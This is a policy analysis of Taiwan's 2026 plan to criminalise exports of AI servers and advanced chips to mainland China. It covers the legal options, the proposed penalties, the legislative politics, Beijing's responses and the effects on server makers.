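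Alignment with the foreign direct product rule could mean that Taiwan enforces at its own ports the controls the US already applies to Taiwanese-made servers, or that it claims authority over goods other countries make with Taiwanese technology. Enforcing the existing controls would be far more practical and would directly address the smuggling of servers from Taiwan.

The promised reform of catch-all controls would fill a different gap by letting officials consider conventional military uses as well as weapons of mass destruction and missiles. Controls on intangible technology could cover designs and technical knowledge sent by email.

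Article 5.2 also requires Taiwan to keep technology from "countries of concern" out of its critical digital infrastructure and to avoid scientific partnerships with those countries' governments, and Article 5.3 requires it to review investment for security risks. If Taiwan makes a new free trade agreement with China, the US may end the deal and restore the earlier tariff. The agreement attaches no such specific penalty to the export control commitments.

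The American promises on security are looser and would not entitle Taiwan to a particular reward. The US will consider how well Taiwan has carried out its security commitments when it decides on tariff exceptions, and "may" consider Taiwan's cooperation when it administers its own export controls.

### The reasons officials gave

Kung connected the plan to American rules most directly. According to Tom's Hardware, he said on 12 October that Taiwan would match the US on some controlled goods because it had made "quite some commitments" in the trade agreement. His remark does not explain why Taiwan agreed to match US controls.

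President Lai pledged in 2025 to address Washington's concerns about export controls, which suggests that the policy began before the trade agreement. The pledge also came before the smuggling cases of 2026. But Taiwan was already negotiating with Washington over tariffs in 2025.

Officials have also said they want to stop diversion. Ho, the deputy economy minister, spoke of illegal transshipment in June. At the legislature's hearing on 2 November, Liu Wei-lien, who heads the International Trade Administration, said extra measures would keep advanced semiconductors and related equipment from reaching countries of concern, 許 reported. Liu was describing cooperation under the agreement, and his words closely followed its clause on diversion, so they are little evidence of a separate Taiwanese motive. The Keelung case is stronger evidence, because it gave the government a practical reason to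 change the law regardless of what Washington wanted. Hsueh Ching-wen, a trade scholar at National Chengchi University, told the same hearing that governments could cooperate on diversion at a technical level without an international agreement.

Named officials have been less explicit about national security. When the two sides signed the agreement, Taiwan linked better export controls to preventing other countries from diverting goods to weapons of mass destruction, according to *U.S., Taiwan sign reciprocal trade pact, bolstering bilateral strategic economic ties*, an account from the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO. That is the traditional purpose of such controls and much narrower than concern about Chinese military AI. Bloomberg's reporters, rather than a named official, described the June plan as a way to protect Taiwan's national security interests.

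The ministry's other reason is commercial. In November it said the measures would secure Taiwan's key position in the global trusted supply chain. According to TIPLO, Taiwan hoped at the signing that stronger controls would support technological exchange with the US, and it promised guidance to help companies avoid international sanctions. For a server maker that depends on Nvidia's chips, good relations with American suppliers and regulators could easily be worth more than some extra sales to China.

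### American pressure and Taiwan's own policy

The order of events suggests that American pressure mattered a great deal. The US restricted AI chip exports to all of China in 2022, and Taiwan did not do the same for more than three years. Kung did not announce work on amending the law until June 2026, after Taiwan had signed an agreement that called for tighter controls and while the US was deciding what tariffs to impose.

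Taiwan's response on forced labour shows how tariff pressure could work. Taiwan had already promised in the agreement to ban imports made with forced labour. On 4 June, after the US had proposed tariffs over the issue, Taiwan said it would set up a mechanism to restrict such imports, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to restrict forced labor-linked imports after U.S. tariff proposal* (2026). Bloomberg reported the chip plan five days later. On 18 June, the day after Kung spoke about amending the law, Premier Cho Jung-tai said he hoped the US would decide its Section 301 investigations in line with the agreement, according to 中央社's *美301調查* (2026).

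For chips, the link with tariffs is more circumstantial. 張 lists USTR's complaints about Taiwan in the November investigation, which include state support for high-tech manufacturing, weak labour protections and past purchases of Russian raw materials, but not chip exports to China. USTR did propose an alternative rate of 25 per cent if it was dissatisfied with Taiwan's consultations and commitments, although the cabinet's trade team was confident that the rate would stay at 15 per cent. This threat came more than a month after Kung had confirmed the plan, so it cannot explain his decision, though it does make the plan riskier to abandon.

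A tariff would hurt Taiwan's companies most if their competitors did not pay it. *美公布產能過剩301調查 擬對台課稅15%不疊加MFN* (郭, 2026) reports that Kung said the companies would not fear competition if the rate stayed at 15 per cent and left them no worse off than companies elsewhere. The US proposed the same rate for Japan and South Korea.

But Taiwan has also bargained. In June, its officials had not yet decided how much of American policy to adopt, and Cheng is withholding the agreement from the legislature until the US settles the tariff.

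Some evidence suggests that Taiwan is following a security policy of its own. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data. In November 2025 prosecutors had raided the homes of a former TSMC executive whom they suspected of leaking trade secrets to Intel, according to the Taipei Times. Because Intel is an American company, a wish to please Washington is unlikely to explain that investigation.

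These cases show that Taiwan will protect its chip technology even from companies in friendly countries. They are weaker evidence of why it would control exports of AI servers. Trade-secret law protects the knowledge that keeps TSMC ahead of its competitors, and a Chinese company that buys a server does not learn how TSMC made the chips inside.

Taiwan's older export rules are better evidence that the idea did not originate with the United States. Until 2012, Taiwan had a criminal control on exports to China that was broader than the one now planned. It gave up that control partly because its companies objected, and for the next 14 years the government gave more weight to trade. Some of the recent pressure to restore criminal penalties has also come from Taiwanese legislators, including Chung, a member of Kung's own party.

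Taiwan dropped its chip restrictions on South Africa after two days in 2025, which shows how uneasy Taipei is about using chips as leverage. Beijing criticised Taiwan's actions even in that short dispute. The chip industry has made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world, and foreign customers might look for other suppliers if they thought a diplomatic quarrel could stop their orders.

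Taiwan's government quickly withdrew from a dispute with South Africa, so it probably would not have chosen a larger one with China without American encouragement. Its reluctance to enter such disputes may also explain why officials present the China plan as a treaty commitment and a measure against smuggling. A rule based on published thresholds would make it easier for customers to believe that Taiwan is restricting chips because of their possible military use rather than to win a diplomatic concession.

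American pressure therefore better explains the plan's timing and its resemblance to US rules, though Taiwan had its own security and commercial reasons to agree. These motives would be easier to tell apart if Washington licensed a sale to China and Taipei refused it, or if Washington dropped its request and Taiwan changed the law anyway.

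## How the ban could become law and what penalties it would carry

In October 2026 Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, told Bloomberg that Taiwan planned to add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled goods. He said that once the measure took effect, sending these products to China would be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. 自由時報 reported his remarks on 16 October and noted that he had not said when the measure would take effect.

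His ministry could make the change itself by rewriting the announcement that names controlled goods and restricted areas. Violators would then face up to five years in prison under Article 27 of the Act. The legislature could instead pass a bill from DPP members that would add an Article 13-2 to the Act and raise the maximum to ten years.

Kung probably meant the announcement, since he spoke of adding goods to a list and relied on an Act that already carries a prison term. Tom's Hardware also reported a planned sentence of five years, the current maximum. In June, Kung had talked about amending laws, but he may have been using "laws" loosely to include the ministry's own rules.

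### Changing the ministry's announcement

The ministry can change its lists of controlled goods and restricted areas without a vote in the legislature, and the official text of Article 13 sets no notice period.

The ministry would have to put AI servers and chips on an export control list, with a technical description so that exporters know which models need a permit. It would also have to extend to these goods the restriction on mainland China, which now covers only twelve kinds of chip-making equipment. Listing them alone would not make these exports a crime.

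Taiwan's export controls on Russia show that the ministry can write a list for a single country. By 2022 its announcement included a separate list of high-tech goods for Russia. But that version did not name Russia as a restricted area, so someone who shipped listed goods there without a permit risked a fine and a trading ban, not prison. A China list on the same model would not do what Kung described.

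The process would probably have four steps:

1. The ministry agrees on the goods and the threshold with the other agencies involved.
2. It publishes a draft and invites comments.
3. It publishes the final announcement in the gazette and on its website.
4. The new rule takes effect on the date the announcement gives.

In December the ministry was still on the first step. The second is to publish a draft, which Taiwan's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires for binding rules unless the matter is too urgent. The ministry allowed 60 days for comments on the 18 items it proposed to control in 2025. If it did the same with a draft published on 15 December 2026, comments would close on 13 February 2027. The ministry could skip this step by claiming urgency, but that would be hard to justify after six months of study.

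A defendant might argue that a ministry should not be able to create a crime by publishing a list. The High Court rejected a similar argument in the GIGAIPC case, which concerned computers for Iran, so courts would probably uphold an announcement. Neither an announcement nor a new statute could add an export charge to the Keelung case, because Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes only acts that were crimes when people committed them.

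The Foreign Trade Act also gives the ministry two broader powers. Under Article 5, it can ban or control trade with a particular country on national security grounds if the cabinet approves, but it must send the measure to the legislature for ratification within a month. Article 6 lets it suspend trade in particular goods, or with a particular place, for reasons that include war, a threat to national security and the needs of international cooperation. Neither power would be enough to carry out the plan Kung described, because the Act's only prison term is in Article 27, which does not cover breaches of these two articles.

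Opponents could still argue that a control on every customer in China is an Article 5 measure and so needs the legislature's approval. That argument looks weak because Article 13 specifically allows the ministry to name restricted areas, and until 2012 the ministry used this power to control all strategic high-tech commodities going to China.

### Draft Article 13-2

The bill grew out of a campaign by Chung Chia-pin, the DPP legislator who questioned Kung in June, and the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese civic group. The union had held three press conferences on the subject in 2026, according to Newtalk新聞's *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (2026). On 26 June Chung joined the union in criticising the four people who had run the trade bureau since the DPP took office in 2016, and he promised to propose an amendment.

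Lai Chung-chiang, who leads the union's think tank, blamed the original mistake on the government of Ma Ying-jeou of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), who was president when Taiwan narrowed the restriction in 2012. 三立新聞網's *晶片走私供共軍造飛彈？* (2026) reports that Lai and Chung wanted Taiwan's restrictions to follow the destinations and product lists that matter to the United States. They also cited foreign news reports that Chinese companies had used Taiwanese-made chips to develop facilities for simulating supersonic missiles.

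中央社 reported that on 1 July Chung told Kung that Taiwan controlled only twelve kinds of equipment for China, compared with more than 10,000 items for other restricted areas. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because each of the twelve kinds can include many products. But none of them covered the chips themselves, which was Chung's main point.

Chung proposed a chip rule modelled on the one for protected species, according to 三立新聞網. That rule, Article 13-1 of the Foreign Trade Act, bans exports of endangered animals and plants without a permit and leaves the ministry to publish the list of species. A similar chip rule would put the ban in the statute, but the ministry would probably still decide which chips it covered.

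The bill that reached the November hearing would require a permit to send certain integrated circuits to China, as well as key materials for semiconductor wafers, components and manufacturing equipment. *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (Sputnik, 2026) reports a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million (roughly US$160,000 to US$310,000). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, drew on Taiwanese media, including the United Daily News. 許 confirms that the bill would raise both prison terms and fines, but gives no amounts.

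The table shows the penalties someone would risk by sending an AI server to mainland China without a permit, assuming the new rules cover the server.

| | Current rules | After a ministry announcement | Under draft Article 13-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest prison term | None | Five years | Ten years |
| Fine | NT$60,000 to NT$3 million from the trade administration, if the server needed a permit | Up to NT$3 million from a court, instead of prison or in addition | NT$5 million to NT$10 million, in addition to prison |
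| Sending it through a third place | No export crime | A crime if the seller knows the server will go on to the mainland | A crime, with resale through a third place also covered |
| Illegal gains | Officials may raise the fine to match them | A court must confiscate them after a conviction | Confiscation is mandatory |
| Who has to approve the change? | No change | The ministry, after consulting other agencies | The legislature |

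### How much the higher penalties would matter

Doubling the maximum sentence would affect even people who received short sentences. Under the Criminal Code, someone sentenced to six months or less can usually ask to pay money instead of going to prison, but only if the maximum for the offence is five years or less. A first-time smuggler convicted under Article 27 could therefore avoid prison, but a ten-year maximum would remove this option.

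Ten years would also be closer to American law, which allows up to 20 years for deliberate export control violations. The trade agreement calls for criminal enforcement by Taiwan but does not specify a sentence.

The higher fine would matter less to a large smuggler than to a small trader. Prosecutors put the illicit profit in the Keelung case at about NT$675 million, so a fine of NT$10 million would be about 1.5 per cent of it. The same fine would exceed the profit of a small trader who made NT$9 million by selling a single server.

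Confiscation is therefore a bigger threat to a large operation than the fine. The Criminal Code already requires courts to confiscate the proceeds of crime, so the bill would add little after a conviction. 許 uses the Chinese term for confiscation by officials rather than by a criminal court, which suggests that the clause is meant for cases without a conviction. In those cases, the Administrative Penalty Act already lets officials raise a fine above the usual maximum, up to the amount the offender gained, so a trader cannot count on keeping what is left after a fine of NT$3 million. Officials can choose whether to use this power, but the bill would make confiscation mandatory.

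The rule against diversion through third places would also add less than it appears to, because prosecutors could rely on the High Court's reasoning in the GIGAIPC case as soon as the ministry made the mainland a restricted destination for AI servers. A clause in the statute would still help them, because another court could read Article 27 more narrowly. The clause could also cover a reseller abroad who never handled the export from Taiwan, although Taiwanese courts might not have jurisdiction over a foreigner who acted entirely outside Taiwan.

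Whether the ban would cover Hong Kong depends on how the bill defines the destination. Sputnik's summary refers to "the mainland", and Taiwanese law normally treats Hong Kong and Macau separately from the mainland area. If the bill uses the same term, it would leave the Hong Kong gap open. But the term may come from Sputnik or a newspaper rather than the bill. 三立新聞網 used "China" for the version that Chung described in July. Legislators could prevent a dispute by naming Hong Kong and Macau in the text.

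### The hearing on 2 November

The legislature's economics committee invited experts to discuss the bill on 2 November. Much of the disagreement 許 reports was about whether Taiwan needed a new article.

Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, thought the ministry could achieve the bill's aims by expanding its announcement, and suggested a separate list of high-tech goods for the mainland. Other scholars agreed that Article 13 already gave the ministry enough authority, and said announcements were more flexible and left more room to add products.

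Lin's proposal is the quickest way to make these exports a crime, provided the ministry also extends the mainland restriction to everything on his list. It would not raise the maximum sentence or fine, because the statute sets both and a ministry cannot change them by announcement.

Wang Guo-chen, an associate research fellow at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, said that the chip supply chain was changing faster and faster, and he wanted rules that could respond more urgently to global conditions. This is a reason to keep technical thresholds out of the statute, because if Article 13-2 named particular chips or performance limits, legislators would have to amend it each time Nvidia released a product that did not fit. Leaving the details to the ministry, as Article 13-1 does for species, could make the article as flexible as Lin's list.

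The best argument for a statute is that it would last. In 2012 officials removed the threat of prison from most exports to China without asking the legislature, and a future government could reverse a new announcement in the same way. With Article 13-2 in force, a minister who opposed the controls could shorten the list of chips but could not lower the penalties or repeal the ban. The minister could also stop the ban from applying to any chips by emptying the list, but would have to explain that decision.

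At the hearing, Hsueh Ching-wen recommended technical cooperation with other governments. This would help under either method because a Taiwanese prosecutor would need Japanese customs records to prove, for example, that a server went from Japan to Hong Kong.

The trade administration did not oppose the bill. According to Sputnik, the administration said the Act already let the ministry announce which goods and areas are controlled. It said it was studying wider controls on advanced semiconductors under existing law and would respect the legislature's decision on an amendment. 台灣大紀元's *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制* (2026) reports that the ministry also saw benefits in amending the law.

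Taiwan would do best to use both methods. The ministry could announce the control first, which would make unauthorised exports a crime within months, and the legislature could raise the penalties later. Waiting for the bill would delay criminalisation for the sake of higher penalties that matter mainly in the most serious cases.

### Checking goods earlier

The legislature's legal bureau, which advises members on bills, separately argued in July that the government should apply its controls at an earlier stage to stop strategic high-tech commodities from leaving by indirect routes, according to 台灣大紀元.

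Exporters now normally apply for a permit once they have a buyer and the transaction documents, and customs officers may inspect the goods shortly before they leave. By then, a smuggler may already have set up a false buyer and prepared convincing papers. Rules could require server makers to verify the buyer and the installation site earlier, before they sign a contract.

The Keelung case partly supports the bureau's view. Customs officers missed more than half of the servers, but Nvidia's checks before the sale also failed, allegedly because of its own manager. An earlier check would work better if someone outside the sales department carried it out, or if officials inspected some of the sites themselves.

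The ministry could probably add such a check through its permit regulations, because Article 13 also lets it set the conditions and procedures for permits. Expanding the product list or lengthening prison sentences would not create one.

### Votes in the legislature

The DPP does not have a majority in the Legislative Yuan, where it won 51 of the 113 seats in the January 2024 election. The KMT won 52, the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) won eight, and independents won two. If every member votes, a bill needs 57 votes to pass, so the DPP would need six from outside the party. The TPP's eight members could provide them without KMT support. The bill could also pass if enough KMT members were absent.

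許's account of the hearing does not give either opposition party's position. The KMT has some reason to resist, since it generally favours closer trade with China and its own government relaxed the restriction in 2012. But KMT members might not want to defend people who smuggle servers to Chinese buyers, particularly buyers who might have military links. They may find it easier to object to the procedure, because the government is asking legislators to help carry out promises in a trade agreement it has not yet sent them. They could reasonably ask to see the agreement first.

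The opposition could vote down a bill but not an announcement, which gives the ministry another reason to prefer an announcement. Fifteen legislators can still send a ministry's order to a committee for review. If the full legislature then decides that the order conflicts with a statute, or covers something that only a statute should, the ministry has two months to correct or repeal it. Opponents would have to argue that the announcement was unlawful, which would be difficult because Article 13 clearly gives the ministry this power.

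The bill still has to pass committee and two more readings. If legislators do not pass it before their term ends in January 2028, it lapses and a member of the next legislature will have to propose it again.

On 8 December 2026, Kung said the ministry had stepped up enforcement of the existing rules at every stage, from briefing companies in advance to inspecting goods at the border, 林 reported. The ministry had still not published a new list or a date for the wider controls.

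## Beijing's reaction

The Taiwan Affairs Office, part of China's cabinet, criticised the plan in June, October and November 2026. Its spokespeople accused the DPP of damaging Taiwan's chip industry to please Washington, but announced no countermeasure. China has several ways to retaliate, including rules from April 2026 that could create difficulties for Taiwanese companies and their engineers in China. But China buys so many Taiwanese components that broad retaliation would hurt its own factories.

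### Chen Binhua's answer on 17 June

Eight days after Bloomberg's story, a reporter asked Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, about the plan at a regular briefing. According to *台当局拟严管AI芯片输入大陆 国台办回应* (2026), published by the state magazine China Today, the reporter said that people in Taiwan saw the plan as President Lai's pledge of loyalty to the United States and thought it would isolate the island's chip industry.

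"If the reports were true", Chen said, the plan would be further proof that the DPP was recklessly pushing to decouple Taiwan's economy from China's to win American support for Taiwan's independence, according to *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He said the plan abused judicial measures to disrupt supply chains and went against market principles. He predicted that it would leave Taiwan's chip industry less room to grow and speed up the loss of its main advantages.

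According to China Today's fuller text, he then said that Chinese AI models led the world's open-source community and that China's brain-computer interfaces had reached early clinical use. He ended by inviting Taiwanese companies to invest in China.

Chen's economic warning is plausible for a broad chip ban but weaker for this plan, because Taiwanese companies that follow American law already sell China few of the most powerful chips and servers. He also did not mention smuggling or the Chinese military, although both were central to the case for the controls.

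Taipei does not appear to have replied to him directly. Kung's remarks to legislators that day were a reply to Chung.

### After the October confirmation

By 21 October Kung had confirmed the plan, so the office's criticism was no longer conditional. Zhang Han, another spokesperson for the office, said that the DPP was following the US in lockstep for its own political gain and obstructing normal business, according to Xinhua's *DPP's push for cross-Strait decoupling doomed to fail* (2026). She also accused the DPP, as Chen had not in June, of pressing Taiwan's leading companies to move production abroad. In Xinhua's Chinese report she compared the party to a son who sells his father's land without regret, because generations of Taiwanese workers and researchers had built up the industry.

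Zhang also said that foreign blockades had never held back China's technology and would be even less able to do so in future. She argued at the same briefing that nobody could separate the two economies. Trade across the Taiwan Strait had reached US$301.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 30.3 per cent more than a year earlier. China bought US$216.3 billion of goods from Taiwan, up 27.8 per cent, and sold it US$84.9 billion.

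These figures support her point about trade better than her point about self-reliance. China bought over a quarter more from Taiwan than it had a year before, so it still needed Taiwanese products. The figures also cannot show how trade would respond to the new controls, which had not taken effect.

Two days after the legislature's November hearing, the office's Zhu Fenglian again accused the DPP of putting political gain ahead of Taiwan's industries and urged companies on both sides to cooperate more closely, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S.* (2026). She announced no measures either.

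Xinhua followed her remarks by reporting that China's computing power for AI had grown by 146 per cent in a year to 2,592 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The agency did not separate Chinese chips from imported ones, so some of the growth may have come from the Nvidia processors that the controls are meant to block.

Beijing used stronger language about Washington than about Taiwan's plan. On 17 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new American rule on remote access and chip exports "typical economic coercion" and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The promise of necessary measures was a stock phrase with no date or target, but the Taiwan Affairs Office had made no such promise in any of its three answers about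 Taiwan's plan.

### What happened after the Huawei and SMIC listing

When Taiwan blacklisted the two companies in June 2025, China's Foreign Ministry, as quoted in the Taipei Times, accused the DPP of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US", which it said would ruin Taiwan's interests. In 2026, Beijing's main argument was still that the DPP harms Taiwan by serving Washington. Its attack on the use of the courts was new, which is unsurprising because the 2025 listing had not threatened anyone in China's supply chain with prison.

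On 9 July 2025, soon after that year's listing, China's Ministry of Commerce put eight Taiwanese organisations on its export control list, which stops Chinese companies from selling them dual-use goods. It is uncertain whether the two actions are connected. The eight included the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology and Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation, which makes military aircraft.

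Beijing may have been retaliating when it blacklisted the eight, since it acted about a month after Taiwan's listing and also used a blacklist. But the ministry justified the decision by accusing the eight of helping separatists, and it acted on the day Taiwan's annual military exercise began. All eight had links to defence, so the blacklist did not affect trade in commercial chips.

Beijing had imposed no penalty over the AI chip plan by early December 2026. At the October briefing, Zhang also defended a penalty in an unrelated dispute. China had sanctioned a company run by the father of Puma Shen, a DPP politician, in June 2025. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Zhang said that the father had then used another of his companies, VWAY, to keep buying Chinese goods and reselling them abroad, and that the office had now punished companies linked to Shen. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs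 Council replied that Beijing was trying to coerce Taiwanese society and interfere in elections.

### Tariffs, materials and blacklists

China has already used tariffs against Taiwan. It suspended preferential rates on 12 petrochemical products in January 2024 and on another 134 products that June, soon after Lai took office. It has also blocked Taiwanese pineapples and fish. Chinese buyers can get most of these goods elsewhere, but advanced chips are much harder to replace.

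Controls on materials could do more damage. Since 2023, China has required permits to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, and in 2025 it added several rare earth elements. Officials could delay or refuse permits for Taiwanese buyers without announcing a new policy. Taiwan's economy ministry has said that most of the rare earth products its industry needs come from Europe, the United States and Japan. That reduces the direct risk, although some of those suppliers depend on Chinese raw materials.

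Blacklists are the easiest of these tools to aim at particular companies. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, in Mizuho Bank's *China Business Quarterly* (2026), counted 119 organisations that China placed on its export control list between January 2025 and 22 June 2026. It counted another 153 organisations and people listed under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law since December 2022. Both totals, which the firm compiled by hand from public notices, include some listings that China later suspended or withdrew.

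Japan is a recent comparison. On 24 February 2026, China put 20 Japanese organisations, including companies and the National Defense Academy, on its export control list and, for the first time, placed 20 more on a watch list. The Japanese journal 外交 (2026) argued that China had stopped being deliberately vague about its view of Japan and was now openly treating the country as a security concern. China has treated Taiwan this way for much longer.

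### The rules of April 2026

On 13 April China published regulations, effective the same day, against what it calls improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, meaning a foreign government's attempt to enforce its own law outside its territory. American export controls on servers shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai are an obvious example of what the regulations target.

Under Article 6, as translated in Xinhua's *Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), officials consider whether the foreign measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign country, and whether the measure harms China or its companies. If they decide the measure is improper, they may announce this publicly. The Ministry of Justice leads the process, according to the law firm CMS.

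No organisation or individual may then carry out the measure or help others do so. Under the article, Chinese citizens and organisations with a special need to comply can apply for permission, but foreigners cannot.

Zheng, Ying and colleagues, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, wrote guides to the rules in English and Chinese. Their Chinese guide describes who is covered:

- foreign states that impose improper measures
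- foreign organisations and people who promote the measures or take part in imposing them
- organisations and people, inside or outside China, who carry them out or help to

China can penalise a state by restricting trade, investment, travel and diplomatic contact. It can also put foreign organisations and people on a new "malicious entity list" if they promote or take part in a measure. Officials can bar those listed from entering, working or living in China, freeze their assets there, and forbid Chinese companies to trade or share data with them. The penalties can extend to companies that a listed party controls, and Article 14 allows lawsuits, according to CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters on trade controls.

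A companion regulation on supply chains came out in the same month. According to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), the two regulations together give China more ways to respond to foreign export controls and "discriminatory de-risking", in which companies cut back their dealings with China.

China's Ministry of Commerce has issued its first blocking order against US sanctions, according to the law firm Reed Smith. CMS, another law firm, says China has also used the April rules against European Union investigations into foreign subsidies. Neither dispute was about Taiwan's export controls.

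### Taiwanese companies and their engineers in China

The April rules apply to measures taken by a foreign state, which makes them awkward for Beijing to use against Taiwan's own export ban. Beijing insists that Taiwan is part of China, but declaring the ban an improper foreign measure would treat Taiwan as a foreign country.

Beijing could more simply target the American controls and punish Taiwanese companies for enforcing them. Taiwan's trade agreement would help Beijing justify this, because Taiwan promises in it to align its rules with American ones. If a company said it had refused a sale to obey Taiwanese law, Chinese officials could answer that the law existed only to carry out the American one.

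Suppose a Chinese customer orders AI servers through the Shanghai subsidiary of a Taoyuan server maker, and headquarters cancels the order because there is no American licence. If China had declared the American control improper, the subsidiary might break Chinese law by helping to cancel. As a company registered in China, it could apply for permission to comply with the American control, but if officials refused, headquarters still could not send the servers. Under Taiwan's planned control, managers in Taoyuan who shipped them without a permit could go to prison.

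Chinese police could not reach the managers in Taoyuan, but they could reach an engineer at the Shanghai office who told the customer that the installation was cancelled. According to the law firm alert published by Mondaq, the rules create substantial personal risk for executives and compliance staff. A junior engineer would probably be a less attractive target than either.

Wu Chia-hsun, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, has also warned that Taiwanese engineers based in places such as Shanghai may face a higher risk of enforcement and of restrictions on leaving China, 商傳媒 reported on 7 December. Her warning is a prediction about a conflict between two sets of laws and does not refer to engineers already detained. Her colleague Liu Meng-chun said that technology competition was shifting from tariffs to security rules, and that companies would need to comply with those rules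 to enter a market.

China has separately tightened its rules on travel. Since 15 September 2026, officials have been able to impose exit bans of six months to three years on Chinese citizens who broke the law abroad in ways that endangered national security (Mok, 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*). The same rules bar foreigners on a countermeasures list from entering. Beijing claims Taiwanese people as its citizens but normally handles their travel under separate rules, so it is unclear how either provision would apply to an engineer from Taiwan. In August, DIGITIMES's *From free flow to tight control* (2026) reported that China was also preparing stricter exit controls for key technical workers.

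### Whether China will retaliate

Bloomberg wrote in June that any move to curb AI chip sales was likely to bring a response from Xi's government. None had come by December, but that does little to disprove the prediction, because Taiwan had not yet issued a rule. China has more legal tools than it had in 2025, and restricting sales to every Chinese buyer is more provocative than listing two companies. Beijing would also find it harder to ignore a Taiwanese court jailing someone for selling to China.

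The trade figures are the best reason to expect restraint from Beijing. More than 80 per cent of what Taiwan sells to China is chips and parts for electronics, according to 商傳媒, and the planned controls would not affect most of that trade. Blocking these goods in response could cost Taiwan a great deal, since it sold China about US$131 billion more than it bought in the first nine months of 2026, but it would also deprive Chinese manufacturers of components that Taiwan was still willing to sell.

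Beijing also wants Chinese companies to use Chinese AI chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged large technology companies from buying some Nvidia processors that Washington allowed them to have. A Taiwanese ban on such hardware would partly serve that policy by reducing competition for Huawei and other Chinese designers. But the profits alleged in the Keelung case suggest that some Chinese buyers are still willing to pay far above the normal price for Nvidia's servers.

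China's trade truce with the United States also gives it a reason for restraint. The truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, and arrangements on critical minerals on 27 January, 商傳媒 reported. If China cut off materials to Taiwan's chip plants, it would hurt Nvidia and other American customers while Beijing and Washington were negotiating. China would have less reason for restraint if the truce collapsed.

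Chen, Zhang and Zhu all criticised the DPP while appealing to Taiwanese business. Broad sanctions would undermine that appeal by hurting the companies Beijing is trying to win over. Beijing is therefore most likely to respond narrowly, for example by adding more defence companies to a blacklist, penalising named officials or suspending tariff preferences on goods China can easily replace. It would probably do so when Taiwan publishes its new list of controlled goods or makes the first arrests under it.

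## Effects on server makers and the limits of enforcement

Taiwan's server makers would lose few lawful sales under the planned controls, because American rules already stop almost all exports of the most powerful AI chips from Taiwan to China. Paperwork would be a larger burden, and much of it could be for servers bound for the United States. A Taiwanese offence would work best against smugglers while a server was still in Taiwan, and would do little about a server that was exported lawfully and then transferred to someone else abroad.

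### Where Taiwan's chips and servers go

Demand for AI pushed Taiwan's exports to a record in October 2026. 何 (2026), in *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高*, reported these figures from the Ministry of Finance:

| Exports in October 2026 | US$ billion | Rise on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All goods, all markets | 96.76 | Almost 60% |
| All goods to the United States | 32.93 | 55.9% |
| All goods to China and Hong Kong | 20.44 | 42.9% |
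| All goods to Southeast Asia (ASEAN members) | 18.46 | 83.8% |
| Computing, communications and audiovisual products, all markets | 47.60 | 72.9% |
| Integrated circuits, all markets | 31.17 | 63% |

Servers, graphics cards, storage and networking equipment helped double exports in the computing category in September, according to 黃 (2026), *台灣出口又噴了！9月衝上872億美元、年增逾6成 進出口、出超「三創高」*. The figures for each market cover all goods, so Taiwan's sales of chips and servers to China must be lower than the US$20.44 billion in the table.

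China matters less to Taiwanese exporters than it used to. In the first ten months of 2026, Taiwan sent 23.8 per cent of its exports to China and Hong Kong, the lowest share in 27 years, while the share going to the United States reached a 36-year high of 31.7 per cent. But sales to China were still growing quickly.

Lawful sales of top AI chips can have made up very little of this trade. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold about US$50 million of H20 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of its US$57 billion revenue. Under the newer licensing route, H200 chips pass through the United States, so they would leave Taiwan as exports to America.

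### The paperwork

Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build servers to order, largely for American cloud companies. Gigabyte also sells servers under its own name. To ship a controlled server to China, any of them would have to find out who would use it, obtain a written assurance from the buyer and declare the end use to the trade administration. The company would also need to keep the order, the assurance and the delivery papers in case officials questioned the sale. American rules already require exporters to keep such records for five years, so a careful company would mostly need to add a Taiwanese form to the records it already keeps.

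How the ministry lists AI servers could matter more to these companies than the ban on China. If it puts the servers on the general control list, a shipment from Foxconn to a data centre in Texas will need a permit too. Exporters can get two-year permits for regular customers, and companies with recognised compliance programmes may not need permits for shipments to the United States. Large manufacturers could probably use both arrangements, but a small firm with a different customer each month would have to apply each time.

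A separate list for China would avoid most of this work, but officials would learn less about servers shipped to other Asian countries, including those that smugglers have used as stopovers. The ministry would do better to use the general list and exempt established exporters' shipments to the United States, but not those to known transit countries.

### What the companies want

Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, said on 8 December that American regulators had never relaxed their supervision, and that companies already checking their customers would notice little difference. He had urged members of the computer industry association to know who their end users were, 林 reported. Technology companies also suggested certifying "non-red" supply chains, those without Chinese involvement, to give businesses a standard to follow.

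Certification could save smaller exporters from investigating every buyer. Its value would depend on how often someone checked the certified companies. Nvidia already had a list of approved buyers, and prosecutors in the Keelung case say a smuggling group got onto it. A certificate might even help smugglers if sellers stopped questioning buyers who had one.

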